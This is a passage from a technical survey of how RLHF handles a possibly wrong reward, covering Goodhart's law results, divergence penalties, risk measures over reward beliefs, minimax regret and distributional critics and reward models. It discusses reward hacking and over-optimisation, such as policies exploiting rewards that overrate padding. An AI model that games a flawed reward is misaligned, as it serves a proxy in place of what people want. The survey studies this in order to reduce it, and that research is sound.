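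Other researchers have worked on the same question without assuming a KL penalty, by asking what happens to the true reward among responses that score above a rising threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. When both are normally distributed, with variances a for the true reward and b for the error and covariance c, the average true reward above a high threshold m is about

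m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With equal variances and no covariance, the true reward rises by half a point for each extra point of learned reward, as in the discussion of Gao's curves. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees that the true reward keeps rising. Without that assumption it can fall: with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of learned reward lowers the true reward by a quarter of a point. But the relation is a straight line in either case, so the true reward can't first rise and then fall.

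The result is worse in their heavy-tailed example, where the true reward is always positive and averages 1, and large errors are more common on bad responses. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls towards zero, its lower bound. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because in this example a lighter tail ties large errors more closely to bad responses. The harm an error does therefore doesn't depend on its tail alone.

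A different penalty can deal with the tails. In the example with a tail of 1/t³, the two policies have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million, so the more extreme policy now gets the larger penalty instead of the smaller one. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting the Rényi divergence, a family that includes log(1 + χ²), caps the gain in learned reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, though not for tails as heavy as 1/t³. Those tails still have finite variance, so the gain can't exceed √χ² standard deviations. With a chi-squared penalty, the best policy weights each response by how far its reward exceeds a threshold, so an overestimate raises the weight linearly, not exponentially.

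In their experiments, the Rényi penalties kept the learned and gold rewards better aligned than KL did. But open reward models often looked light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers had to create the heavy tails by transforming the rewards or attacking the reward model. The theorem also limits only how far the learned reward can rise, so it doesn't guarantee that the true reward will rise too.

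### Policy entropy and state entropy

Outside language modelling, many RL algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A bonus for policy entropy rewards random choices of action, while a bonus for state entropy rewards visiting many different states. Each protects against a different set of reward errors. The comparison below uses β for the size of the bonus and gives the adversary no extra budget.

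| Penalty or bonus | What may not exceed 1 | What the adversary subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Average of exp(Δ/β) over actions, weighted by the reference policy | β log(π/π_ref) |
| Policy entropy | Average of exp(Δ/β) over actions, equally weighted | β log(number of actions × π) |
| State entropy | Average of exp(Δ/β) over states, equally weighted | β log(number of states × share of visits) |

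In the last row, Δ is the average overestimate in a state, given how the policy acts there. The policy-entropy row follows from treating entropy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. An earlier analysis by Eysenbach and Levine left out the reference policy, so its set of rewards excluded the original reward, and it suggested that a larger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues show that including the reference policy removes the problem without changing the best policy.

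A world with 100 states illustrates the difference between the two entropies. If an agent divides its time equally among ten states, the state-entropy adversary subtracts β log 10, or 2.3β, from the reward in each. If the agent divides its time equally among 50, the adversary can subtract only 0.69β. Policy entropy doesn't measure this spread. An agent can choose its actions somewhat randomly and still stay close to a single route, which leaves it exposed to an error that affects the whole route.

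Ashlag and colleagues tested this by training agents to cross an empty grid and then changing the grid. When they moved the goal to a random place, which changes the reward function, policy entropy helped and adding state entropy helped more. State entropy also did best when a large wall blocked part of the grid, while policy entropy had a slight advantage against small scattered obstacles. The state-entropy agents also received some policy entropy to keep training stable, so the results don't show how well state entropy works alone. The benefit depended on having enough trial runs to estimate the entropy. In a robot task, agents trained with few runs per estimate could do worse than those with policy entropy, even though their scores on the original task hardly changed.

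Neither bonus is a natural replacement for the KL penalty in language models. Both use an even spread as the safe default, and a model that gave every token equal probability would write gibberish.

Entropy bonuses also don't provide every kind of robustness. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no reward-independent penalty can exactly reproduce a worst case over transition probabilities. If the reward is the same everywhere, changing the transitions can't change the return, so the penalty would have to be zero. They also prove that an entropy bonus of any size can lower a policy's CVaR by an arbitrarily large amount in some environments, because it encourages varied behaviour even where that makes returns more erratic. A policy can therefore be robust to errors in the reward function and still have a high risk of a bad outcome when the reward function is right.

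## Which formalism fits a reward that may be wrong?

Suppose designers have several candidate reward functions and a probability for each. If they only want the highest expected reward, they can replace all the candidates with their average. Wang and colleagues, who proposed minimising regret in RLHF, call this the mean-reward reduction:

the average over r of J(π, r) = J(π, r̄),

where r̄(x, y) is the average of the rewards that the candidates give to response y. As with Xu and Mannor's nested sets, this works because the return is linear in the rewards. If one candidate with probability 0.7 gives a response 8 points and another with probability 0.3 gives it 0, the response counts as a certain 5.6. A KL penalty makes no difference, because it doesn't involve the reward.

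A designer who learns a distribution over reward functions and then maximises the expected reward gets the same policy as one who knows only the average reward function. The spread of the distribution can help the designer decide what to ask raters next, but it changes the policy only if the objective includes some form of caution.

A derivation by Hahami and colleagues seems to contradict this. It treats exp(r/β) as proportional to the chance that a response is "optimal" and averages this over the belief, which gives an effective reward of β log E[exp(r/β)]. For the response above, this is about 7.6 at β = 1, well over the mean. But an agent maximising expected reward minus a KL penalty has no reason to average exponentials of rewards instead of the rewards themselves. The derivation also favours responses that the candidates disagree about, and Hahami and colleagues switch to a pessimistic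 formula when the aim is to prevent reward hacking.

### Three responses and two reward functions

A language model can answer a prompt with response A, B or C. The designers give reward function r₁ a probability of 0.7 and r₂ a probability of 0.3, as they might if seven of ten reward models matched r₁ and the other three matched r₂. The reward model used in training has learned r₁.

- A is worth 8 under r₁ and 0 under r₂.
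- B is worth 5 on average under both, but any one rater scores it 1 or 9 with equal chance.
- C is worth 4 under both.

Suppose also that training draws a single rater's score each time, so that B's spread is visible to the algorithm.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over both reward functions | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Distributional RL on the learned reward, acting on the mean | 8 | (1 + 9)/2 = 5 | 4 | A |
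| CVaR at 50% of the learned return | 8 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Worst case over r₁ and r₂ | 0 | 5 | 4 | B |
| CVaR at 30% over reward functions | 0 | 5 | 4 | B |
| CVaR at 50% over reward functions | (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 8)/0.5 = 3.2 | 5 | 4 | B |
| CVaR at 50% over reward functions and raters pooled | 3.2 | 1 | 4 | C |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 8 − 8 = 0 or 5 − 0 = 5, so 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 or 5 − 5 = 0, so 3 | 8 − 4 = 4 or 5 − 4 = 1, so 4 | A 3/8, B 5/8 |

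CVaR of the learned return lowers B's score, although B's average is correct, and leaves A's at 8, which may be badly wrong. With a frozen reward model, B would score a constant 5 and A would still rank higher.

In the two rows for CVaR over reward functions, the agent averages B's scores over the raters before applying any caution. It then considers only the least favourable part of the belief, which at 30 per cent is r₂ alone. B stays ahead of A until the level passes 80 per cent. The pooled version treats the choice of rater and the choice of reward function as a single random draw. B's worst half then consists entirely of 1s, so the agent picks C, even though B is a point better than C on average whichever reward function is true.

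The agent minimizes its worst-case regret by mixing A and B. If it gives A with probability p and B otherwise, it falls short of the best policy by 3(1 − p) under r₁ and by 5p under r₂. These are equal at p = 3/8, where the regret is 1.875.

The same risk measure at the same level gives A, B or C depending on what the designer treats as uncertain. That choice matters more here than the choice between a risk measure and a worst case. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) accordingly classifies methods twice, by their source of uncertainty and by whether their objective is risk-sensitive or robust. Petrik uses the name soft-robust RL for the objective

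Risk over models [ average return under each model ],

in which ordinary chance averages out inside the brackets and only ignorance of the model attracts caution. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws the same line and argues that risk from not knowing the model is the more pertinent one for RL. With *SENTINEL* (2021), designers can set a separate risk measure for each source and combine the two.

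As in the example of the unreliable kitchen, the reason to average over outcomes first is that luck evens out over many instances, while ignorance doesn't. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Meraklı and Küçükyavuz, 2019) gives the example of the total cost of stocking many kinds of supplies.

For a language model, this assumes that the same error recurs across prompts, as it does when the learned reward overrates padding. If each prompt instead had an independent 30 per cent chance of an error, A's average over 10,000 answers would almost certainly be within 0.2 of 5.6, and maximising the mean would be sensible.

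### Risk measures over a belief about rewards

Risk-sensitive RL can address a wrong reward if the risk measure is applied to a belief over reward functions instead of to returns. Operations researchers were doing this well before RLHF. In *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor (2010) applied value at risk to models instead of outcomes. They studied policies that maximise a percentile, meaning the expected return that a policy reaches with, say, 90 per cent probability under the belief.

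The percentile problem is intractable in general, but Meraklı and Küçükyavuz note that it becomes efficient to solve when the rewards follow a normal distribution. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so under such a belief it is normal too. If the rewards are independent and each has standard deviation s, the return that the policy reaches with 90 per cent probability is

J(π, r̄) − 1.28 · s · √(Σ μ(s, a)²),

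where μ(s, a) is again the visit frequency. Gadot and colleagues' formula for the worst case over all reward functions within a Euclidean distance of 1.28s is identical. In this case, then, being risk-averse about the reward function and being robust to it are the same problem.

Because percentiles ignore how bad the worst cases are, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use CVaR. Their agent infers a reward function from demonstrations, which usually fit many reward functions, so it ends up with a belief instead of a single answer. It then maximises

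λ · (average return over the belief) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the return over the belief).

For a finite sample of reward functions, this is a linear program, much like the one for the worst case over a list of candidates. In the example with three responses and CVaR at 30 per cent, the agent chooses B until λ passes 0.89 and A after that.

Brown and colleagues object both to planning for the worst case and to maximising the mean. An agent that plans for the worst case might never cross an unfamiliar patch of red floor, because it could be lava, and a car that plans only to avoid rare disasters might never merge onto a busy highway. An agent that maximises the mean treats an unknown object the same way whether it is driving a car or vacuuming a carpet.

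They tested the blend on a factory machine with four stages of ageing, where the cost of not replacing parts has a low average but an increasingly long tail. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the belief and set CVaR to cover the worst 1 per cent. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ produced policies that gave up a little average return for a large improvement in the tail. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear program with policy gradients and infers the belief from preferences between runs, which brings it closer to RLHF.

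CVaR at level α is the worst average reward that an adversary can produce by multiplying each candidate's probability by up to 1/α. By the mean-reward reduction, every reweighted belief is equivalent to a single reward function, its average. CVaR over a belief is therefore a worst case over a set of reward functions, and the level determines the set. At 50 per cent, the adversary can raise the probability of r₂ from 0.3 to 0.6, which lowers the average reward of A to 3.2. At 30 per cent, it can raise the probability to 1, so the set includes r₂ itself. A designer who picks 50 per cent should not treat 3.2 as the least A can earn, because A earns 0 if r₂ is true.

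The entropic risk penalizes the adversary for reweighting instead of capping the reweighting. Hahami and colleagues apply it to each response's distribution of possible rewards, which gives 4.9 for A at β = 10 and 1.2 at β = 1. Researchers already use its two limits, the mean and the lowest score, to combine the scores of several reward models. They also use the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which equals the entropic risk when the belief is normal. When the belief isn't normal, this rule can subtract too much. At β = 1 it values A at −1.12, although neither candidate gives A less than 0.

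Hahami and colleagues' formula treats each response separately, while Brown and colleagues compute the risk of the policy's whole return. The difference matters when a policy can hedge. If the restaurant host thinks the friend is equally likely to prefer either place, CVaR at 50 per cent is 0 for each restaurant but 1/2 for the even split.

A method meant to measure uncertainty about the reward can easily end up mixing it with other kinds of uncertainty. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) want their agent to be wary of behaviour that people have rarely compared, because the learned reward there rests on little data. They fit a distribution of rewards using a prior that is more confident about runs with more comparisons. They then draw rewards from this distribution, learn the distribution of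 returns with quantile regression, and maximise CVaR. The spread of returns therefore includes both uncertainty about the reward and noise in the environment.

Their test environments don't separate the two either. In one grid, the risky area replaces the agent's action with a random one 10 per cent of the time. Routes through the area therefore vary more, so each route appears in fewer comparisons. A policy that avoids the area could be avoiding the noise, the scarce data or both. In a test with a simulated ant, the method spent 21.8 steps per run in the risky region, compared with 46.1 to 68.5 for four rival methods. Its average return over the worst tenth of runs was also better than theirs (−2,215 against −2,592 for the best of them), though its overall average was lower than all four.

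Drawing a separate reward at every step can also make an agent greatly underestimate how wrong the return might be. Suppose the reward is off by one point in an unknown direction on each of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the error in the return has a standard deviation of 10. If a single mistake in the reward function causes them all in the same direction, the return is off by 100. An agent that samples each step's reward separately plans as if the errors were independent, even when they share a cause.

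### Reward functions that the belief leaves out

If we add a padded response, D, that scores 9 under both r₁ and r₂ but is really worth −20, every objective in the table selects D, because neither candidate reward penalises it and reweighting the two can't add a third. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee safety and is robust only with respect to the agent's own uncertainty.

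A little doubt may not change the agent's choice either. Suppose the designers give 1 per cent probability to a third reward function, r₃, which values D at −20 and agrees with r₂ about the rest. CVaR at 30 per cent can raise that weight to at most 3.3 per cent, so D still scores 8.0 and beats B. The agent switches to B only when the probability of r₃ exceeds about 4.1 per cent. Under a plain worst case over the candidate functions, which ignores their probabilities, the agent switches however improbable r₃ is, but only if someone has included r₃ among the candidates.

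Wang and colleagues' method doesn't require a list of candidate rewards. It starts from a belief that puts all its probability on the learned reward. Reweighting can't change such a belief, so the adversary may instead move probability to any other reward function, as long as the average distance moved is at most δ. This average is a Wasserstein distance. For each prompt, the distance between two reward functions is the sum of the absolute differences between their rewards for every response.

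Wang and colleagues prove that the mean reward functions the adversary can reach are exactly those within δ of the learned one. The adversary can reach any of them by putting all the probability on it. Spreading the probability over several reward functions doesn't extend the range, because their average is never further from the learned one than they are on average. With a large enough δ, the set includes reward functions that nobody thought of.

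The drawback is that the set has no information about which scores are suspect. If the learned scores of A, B, C and D are 8, 5, 4 and 9, the adversary needs a budget of 29 to lower D to −20, and it could use the same budget to lower any other score by 29 instead. An agent that maximises the worst-case value therefore gives each response a probability of 1/4. If D really is worth −20 and the other scores are right, this earns −0.75 on average, which is much better than −20 but much worse than the 5 points it could have had from B. A language model that gave every response the same probability would again produce gibberish.

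So a belief can direct caution to particular responses, but it doesn't protect against errors to which it gives no probability. A distance-based set leaves out fewer possible errors but barely distinguishes between responses. For padding, a belief is more useful than a distance-based set if it includes at least one candidate reward that penalises padding. Whether real reward models disagree in the right places is an empirical question, whichever formalism is used.

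### The mean, the worst case and regret

Maximising the mean reward is easier to defend than its reputation suggests. If the belief about the reward is accurate, no other policy gets a higher reward on average, and the policy's expected reward is an unbiased forecast. This approach also doesn't require choosing a risk level. Hahami and colleagues add that when β is large, all their pessimistic rules give nearly the same answer as the mean.

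But the score from one fitted reward model differs from the mean score under a belief about the reward function. In the example, the fitted model gives A a score of 8, while A's mean is 5.6. Over-optimisation of one learned reward is therefore weak evidence against averaging properly over plausible reward functions. The better argument against using the mean is that designers release one model under one true reward function. If they choose A, they don't get the average of 5.6 that justified the choice, and a belief that is even slightly too confident can hide a very bad result.

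Optimizing for the worst case needs no probabilities, and it gives a lower bound on the true reward if the candidate set contains that reward. Hahami and colleagues think that taking the lowest candidate score suits a reward model that could be arbitrarily wrong in some direction, but note that it ignores the rest of the distribution. One faulty candidate can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose the designers add a reward model that matches r₁ except that it mistakenly gives B a score of 0. The agent then chooses C, which loses a point under both r₁ and r₂.

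Regret is a less demanding criterion than worst-case value, since a low reward counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better. Wang and colleagues formalise this argument for reward models that rank responses correctly but get the sizes of the differences wrong. They prove that, in this case, minimising the largest regret yields at least as much true reward as maximising the worst-case value for the same budget δ.

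This is because the worst-case objective equals the expected learned reward minus δ times the largest probability given to any one response. The penalty is the same whether that response is the best or the worst. With learned scores of 8, 5 and 4 for responses A, B and C, and a budget δ of 6, the worst-case policy gives each response a probability of 1/3, while the regret policy gives A 5/6 and B 1/6. If the learned scores are right, the regret policy has an expected reward of 7.5 and the worst-case policy 5.67.

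If A is really worth 2, which is still within the budget, the regret policy earns 2.5 and the worst-case policy earns 3.67. The theorem doesn't apply, because A is no longer the best response. This is a serious limitation for over-optimisation, where the problem is that the reward model ranks some bad responses above good ones. The regret policy relies more on the ranking, so it gains more when the ranking is right and can lose more when it is wrong.

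Wang and colleagues also compare how the two guarantees depend on coverage, meaning how often each kind of response appeared in the reward model's training data. The worst-case guarantee gets weaker when a policy often writes responses that were rare in the data. The regret guarantee depends on the difference between the policy and its plausible rivals. If two policies both write a rare kind of response half the time, a mistake in its score affects both equally and cancels out. But a plausible rival that relies heavily on rare responses weakens the regret guarantee even if the chosen policy avoids them.

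Regan and Boutilier mention that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. An older, well-known objection to the method is that its answer can depend on options nobody would choose. In the earlier example, the regret-minimising probabilities for A, B and C were 3/8, 5/8 and 0. Adding a response E worth −20 under r₁ and 8 under r₂ raises the best possible reward under r₂ from 5 to 8. Giving A then becomes more regrettable under r₂, and the best policy is to give B every time, even though E itself gets no probability. For a language model with a vast number of possible responses, the result may depend on which of them the designers include in the comparison.

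### When raters disagree

The example treats the 1s and 9s for B as noise, and in that case 5 is the right value. This is reasonable if the same person might give either score on different days. It is less obviously right if half of users reliably love B and half reliably hate it, because a user who hates B gets 1 point every time, and more answers won't raise that user's average.

Wang and colleagues define the true reward as the average over the population of users, and under that definition B is better than C. A designer who cares more about the worst-served users could reasonably prefer C, which gives everyone 4, and CVaR over users is one way to express that preference. Using CVaR this way reflects a judgement about how to weigh people's interests and does not protect against a mistaken reward. If the model can identify which kind of user it is talking to, it can avoid the trade-off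 by giving B to those who love it and C to the others, for an average of 6.5.

Comparisons may also fail to recover the average. Suppose each rater compares B with C according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Those who value B at 1 prefer it to C 4.7 per cent of the time, and those who value it at 9 prefer it 99.3 per cent of the time. Overall, B wins 52 per cent of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices puts B only 0.08 points ahead of C, although B's true average is 1 point higher. An agent that maximises this learned reward isn't maximising average satisfaction, even if it averages well over reward functions.

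Disagreement deserves the most caution when some raters have information that the reward model lacks. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but isn't among the reward model's inputs. It proposes learning a distribution of scores for each response, which can reveal that hidden context is present and allows risk-sensitive optimisation over those scores. Xu and colleagues contrast this with their own method, which is meant for uncertainty due to limited data.

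For instance, the raters who gave B a 1 may have checked one of its claims and found it false, while the others accepted it without checking. The spread then suggests that B may be worth 1 to everybody, so it should be treated as uncertainty about the reward function rather than noise. Using the pooled CVaR to choose C over B seemed needlessly cautious before, but it would be right here. Checking the claim would be better still, because B may be worth 9 if the claim is true.

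## How has distributional reinforcement learning been used to fine-tune language models?

Researchers have used learned distributions in the critic and in the reward model. The reward model scores a response, and the critic is a network that predicts that final score from the part written so far.

When the reward model is frozen, the spread of returns that a perfect critic predicts for a single response comes only from the language model's sampling. The spread that a distributional reward model predicts comes mostly from differences in ratings, both between people and between responses that the model represents similarly. Neither spread measures uncertainty about which reward function is true.

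### When a critic helps

PPO uses its critic to decide which tokens deserve credit. When the only reward arrives at the end and there is no discounting, a common version gives each token the advantage

G − V(s),

where G is the final score and V(s) is the critic's prediction just before the token. Tokens with positive advantages become more likely. GRPO has no critic. It samples several responses to a prompt and compares each score with their average.

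Much current training follows GRPO, which doesn't use a critic, because accurate critics for large models are difficult and expensive to train. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that long tasks need critics anyway, since a single score at the end gives little information about which step mattered.

In this version of PPO, the critic subtracts the same number from the score of every continuation of a given text. It therefore can't change which continuation the training favours on average, only how noisy the updates are. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, work out when it reduces the noise. Their test is the explained variance,

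1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G).

Suppose half of the partial responses have a 20 per cent chance of success and half have an 80 per cent chance. The success rates have a variance of 0.09, and chance adds 0.16 to the variance of the scores. A perfect critic removes the 0.09, so its explained variance is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. A critic with random errors of about 0.3 adds 0.09 back, which reduces the explained variance to zero. With larger errors, subtracting the average score works better than subtracting the critic's prediction.

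EVPO calculates this figure for every batch and uses the critic only when the figure is positive. Pan and colleagues tested it on two grid games, a simulated shopping site and mathematics, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. PPO clearly beat GRPO on the first three tasks, scoring 31 per cent against GRPO's 16 per cent on the box-pushing game Sokoban, for example. The two were about level on mathematics. EVPO did best on all four tasks, with 60 per cent on Sokoban. These are each method's best validation scores during training, so they overstate how well all the methods perform.

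The critic's explained variance on Sokoban stayed low for roughly the first 150 steps. In another game, adding noise to a trained critic made the policy worse, which supports a causal link between the critic's accuracy and the policy's performance. Critics seem useful in long tasks once they have learned enough. Pan and colleagues used automatic scores throughout and caution that learned reward models may behave differently.

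*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that, across nine checkpoints, explained variance also had a correlation of 0.98 with how well a critic ranks attempts at the same problem. Both improve during training, which would by itself produce a high correlation.

### Distributions in the critic

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi et al., 2025) replaces PPO's single value prediction for each token with 200 quantiles. Three output heads on a shared network each predict all 200, and the algorithm averages their predictions.

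The training loss combines quantile regression with seven other terms, several of which treat the two tails differently. One penalty pulls the lowest tenth of the predicted quantiles together if they are more spread out than the target's, and another pushes the highest tenth apart if they are less spread out. These penalties are meant to dampen misleading low scores while preserving high ones worth exploring. A further term makes the three heads agree.

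DVPO then calculates an advantage for each quantile and averages the 200 results into one number for the policy update. Because the calculation only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, this average equals the advantage ordinary PPO would compute from the mean of the quantiles. Two critics with the same means therefore produce the same policy update even if their tails differ, so the tail penalties can help only by changing the means that the network learns.

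*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, February 2026) replaces the separate quantiles with a flow. The network learns velocities that carry random starting numbers to possible final scores. In training, it takes a starting number and a target score and learns the velocity that would carry the number to the score in a straight line. To make a prediction, it moves 50 starting numbers and sorts the results, which serve as quantiles. DFPO also calculates advantages quantile by quantile and adds penalties on the tails and on inconsistent paths.

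Both papers start from Qwen3-8B and use deliberately imperfect rewards. In mathematics and science, the model answered each question five times, and its most common answer became the label. For DVPO, a mathematics question was kept only if at least three of the five answers agreed, and a science question only if at least two did. This left 31,209 mathematics questions and 10,075 science questions, some with wrong labels. In the dialogue task, the model acted as a telephone assistant. A reward model trained on 36,000 labelled examples provided the reward, and GPT-4o separately rated the finished conversations.

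| Method | Dialogue | After training on mathematics | After training on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 86.3 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GRPO | 27.8 | 35.4 | 35.8 |
| PPO | 61.5 | 34.8 | 37.3 |
| Reinforce++ (no critic) | 81.1 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
| PPO with a worst-case critic | formatting failed | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| FlowRL | formatting failed | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| DVPO | 86.8 (shorter run) | 39.7 | 39.6 |
| DFPO | 87.3 | 39.3 | 40.3 |

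The last two columns show average accuracy (%) on the same seven mathematics and science tests. The DVPO row comes from the earlier paper and the rest from the later one, whose models were trained on dialogue for 1,000 steps. The worst-case critic learns from the lowest of its own value predictions, so its pessimism applies to those predictions rather than to the reward function.

The lead over PPO is about five points after training on mathematics, but it is less reliable than it appears. More than half of DVPO's lead comes from one competition, AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On GPQA, normally a multiple-choice test with four options, every method scored below 6 per cent, whereas guessing would score 25. Those scores may reflect the test's format more than scientific knowledge. After mathematics training, Reinforce++ also scored about 1.5 points higher in the second paper than in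 the first, a larger difference than DFPO's 0.6-point lead over FlowRL in the second paper.

The distribution itself does not explain the gains either. When its critic used quantile regression alone, DVPO scored 36.6 after training on science, below ordinary PPO. Making the heads agree added 1.4 points, and the tail and mean penalties added another 1.6. With 500 quantiles instead of 200, the full method's score fell to 37.6, about level with PPO. In DFPO, adding the penalty on the average of each tail raised the score by 0.03.

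The dialogue results are more striking, because PPO did well in the shorter run, scoring 85.2, and then collapsed. With the worst-case critic, the learned reward looked good while the responses grew long and incoherent, which resembles over-optimisation. DFPO avoided the collapse but finished only one point above the starting model, and a method that barely changed the policy would have looked almost as robust. Comparing the methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model would help show whether DFPO learned better or just changed the policy less.

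Like other distributional learners, both critics predict the recorded score, whether or not it is correct. If a mathematics problem is labelled with the wrong answer, that answer still scores one point higher than the right one after the critic's prediction is subtracted. Other versions of PPO rely more on the critic, which can bias the update, but this bias does not move it towards the true reward.

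A distributional critic could still make training steadier. It treats wrong labels as random variation, and averaging over them can make its predictions less erratic. This is robustness to scattered errors, but the harmful errors in over-optimisation are undeserved high scores, which fall in the upper tail that DVPO deliberately keeps wide. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that badly specified supervision can still degrade DVPO's performance.

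When each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the mean score is the chance of success, which determines the whole distribution of the final score. Learning the quantiles therefore adds no information beyond the mean, so any benefit from a distributional critic must come from how it learns.

*Start Classifying* (2026) tests this idea more cleanly. Its critic divides the range of values into 101 bins and predicts a probability for each, but passes only the mean to an unchanged PPO update. The critic's training target spreads probability over several neighbouring bins rather than one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 18.7 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent under standard PPO.

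A critic that split each target between two neighbouring bins, as C51 does, gave 17.6 per cent. Putting the whole target in the nearest bin gave 14.9 per cent, which was worse than PPO. A critic with just two bins, for success and failure, gave 15.5 per cent. More outputs alone therefore don't help, and neither does treating success as a classification problem. Smoothing the targets does seem to help, but the designers choose the width of the smoothing, so part of the critic's spread reflects that choice rather than uncertainty. The smoothed critic's predictions were also better calibrated, which fits the older evidence that distributional learning helps mainly through the loss and the features it produces.

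*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Zhu and colleagues cite as earlier work, learns the distribution of final scores that the reference policy would get and uses the whole distribution to guide generation. The mean score isn't enough because, under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by the average of exp(score/β) over the reference policy's continuations.

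Suppose one token always leads to a score of 5, while another leads to 0 or 9 with equal chance. The first has the higher mean. At β = 1, however, the averages of the exponentiated scores are 148 and about 4,050, so if the reference policy gives both tokens equal probability, the best policy chooses the second about 27 times as often as the first. It does so because it can steer towards the 9 with later tokens, but it will also do this when the reward model has assigned the 9 by mistake.

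### Distributions in the reward model

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes an early example, the quantile reward model (QRM), which is trained on absolute ratings instead of comparisons. The ratings cover 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and code style. A frozen Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters turns each prompt and response into features. For each attribute, 19 linear regressions trained with the quantile loss predict the quantiles from 5 to 95 per cent.

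A second network takes the prompt and outputs a weight for each attribute. QRM then combines the attributes by taking a weighted average of their quantiles at each level. The network learns the weights from comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the mean of the combined distribution. Dorka calls this distribution a mixture, but it can hide conflicts between attributes. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, equal weights give 0.5 at every quantile, so the combined distribution has no spread.

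Dorka states that the model targets aleatoric uncertainty, but the spread covers any variation that the features don't predict. This includes disagreement between raters and real differences in quality between responses that the frozen model's features don't distinguish.

QRM scored 91.2 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better of two responses higher. ArmoRM, a similar model that predicts single numbers, scored 90.8. The difference is small, and Dorka expected the main benefit to come from using the distribution in RL.

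Dorka replaced the mean reward with the average of −exp(−λr) over the reward quantiles r, which ranks responses in the same order as the entropic risk with β = 1/λ. If two responses have the same mean reward, the one that raters disagree about therefore scores lower.

Dorka trained two Llama-3 policies, one on this utility and one on the mean. The first had higher predicted quantiles from 5 to 25 per cent, and the mean reward was about the same for both. Dorka concludes that the first policy produces fewer very bad responses. However, QRM was used both to train the policies and to measure the results. If QRM scores padding too highly at every quantile, padded responses would raise all these numbers. The experiment shows that training can raise the low quantiles QRM predicts, but it does not show that people would find fewer responses terrible.

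In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compare the spread of their model's predicted ratings with human judgments. The model, DRM, starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a possible set of ratings remains. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of ratings, which can have several peaks.

One test compared DRM's samples with a dataset in which several people had rated each response from 0 to 4. For 43 per cent of the responses, helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points. DRM's distributions had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.80 from the human ones, against 1.03 for a single overall distribution applied to every response. DRM's distributions had separate clusters for 63 per cent of the responses that polarised raters, but also for 38 per cent of those on which raters nearly agreed. So the spread of DRM's samples represents disagreement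 between raters, but only roughly. For ratings of correctness, the single overall distribution was closer to the human ratings on two of three measures.

DRM averaged 66.2 on standard reward-model tests, compared with 64.1 for a later version of QRM and 62.3 for ArmoRM. Its lead over QRM comes entirely from one benchmark, RMB. Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer model of similar size that predicts a single score, averaged 76.9, so a distributional output is not the main thing that makes a reward model accurate.

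Using the spread of the predicted reward to choose responses helped only slightly. When Wang and colleagues ranked 32 candidates by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, accuracy rose from 57.64 to 57.80 per cent. Skipping the 30 per cent of cases where the top choices were hardest to separate helped more, by 2.8 points on average. But two choices can be hard to separate just because their means are close, and an ordinary reward model could be used to detect that too.

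An 8-billion-parameter model trained by RL with DRM as the reward scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 73.6 with the reward model that DRM was built on and 71.5 with ArmoRM. DRM's standard score is the mean of its samples, so this small gain is better evidence that DRM's average predictions are good than that caution helps.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim to reduce reward hacking. Its model, PURM, predicts the mean and standard deviation of the reward for each response and learns both from ordinary preference comparisons. To predict which of two responses is preferred, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over their reward distributions, so a larger spread moves the prediction towards 50 per cent.

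A single comparison can't determine both the gap in scores and their spread. A gap of 1.4 points with no spread gives a win probability of about 80 per cent, and so does a gap of 2.2 points with a combined standard deviation of 2. The network can only separate the gap from the spread by using patterns across many comparisons.

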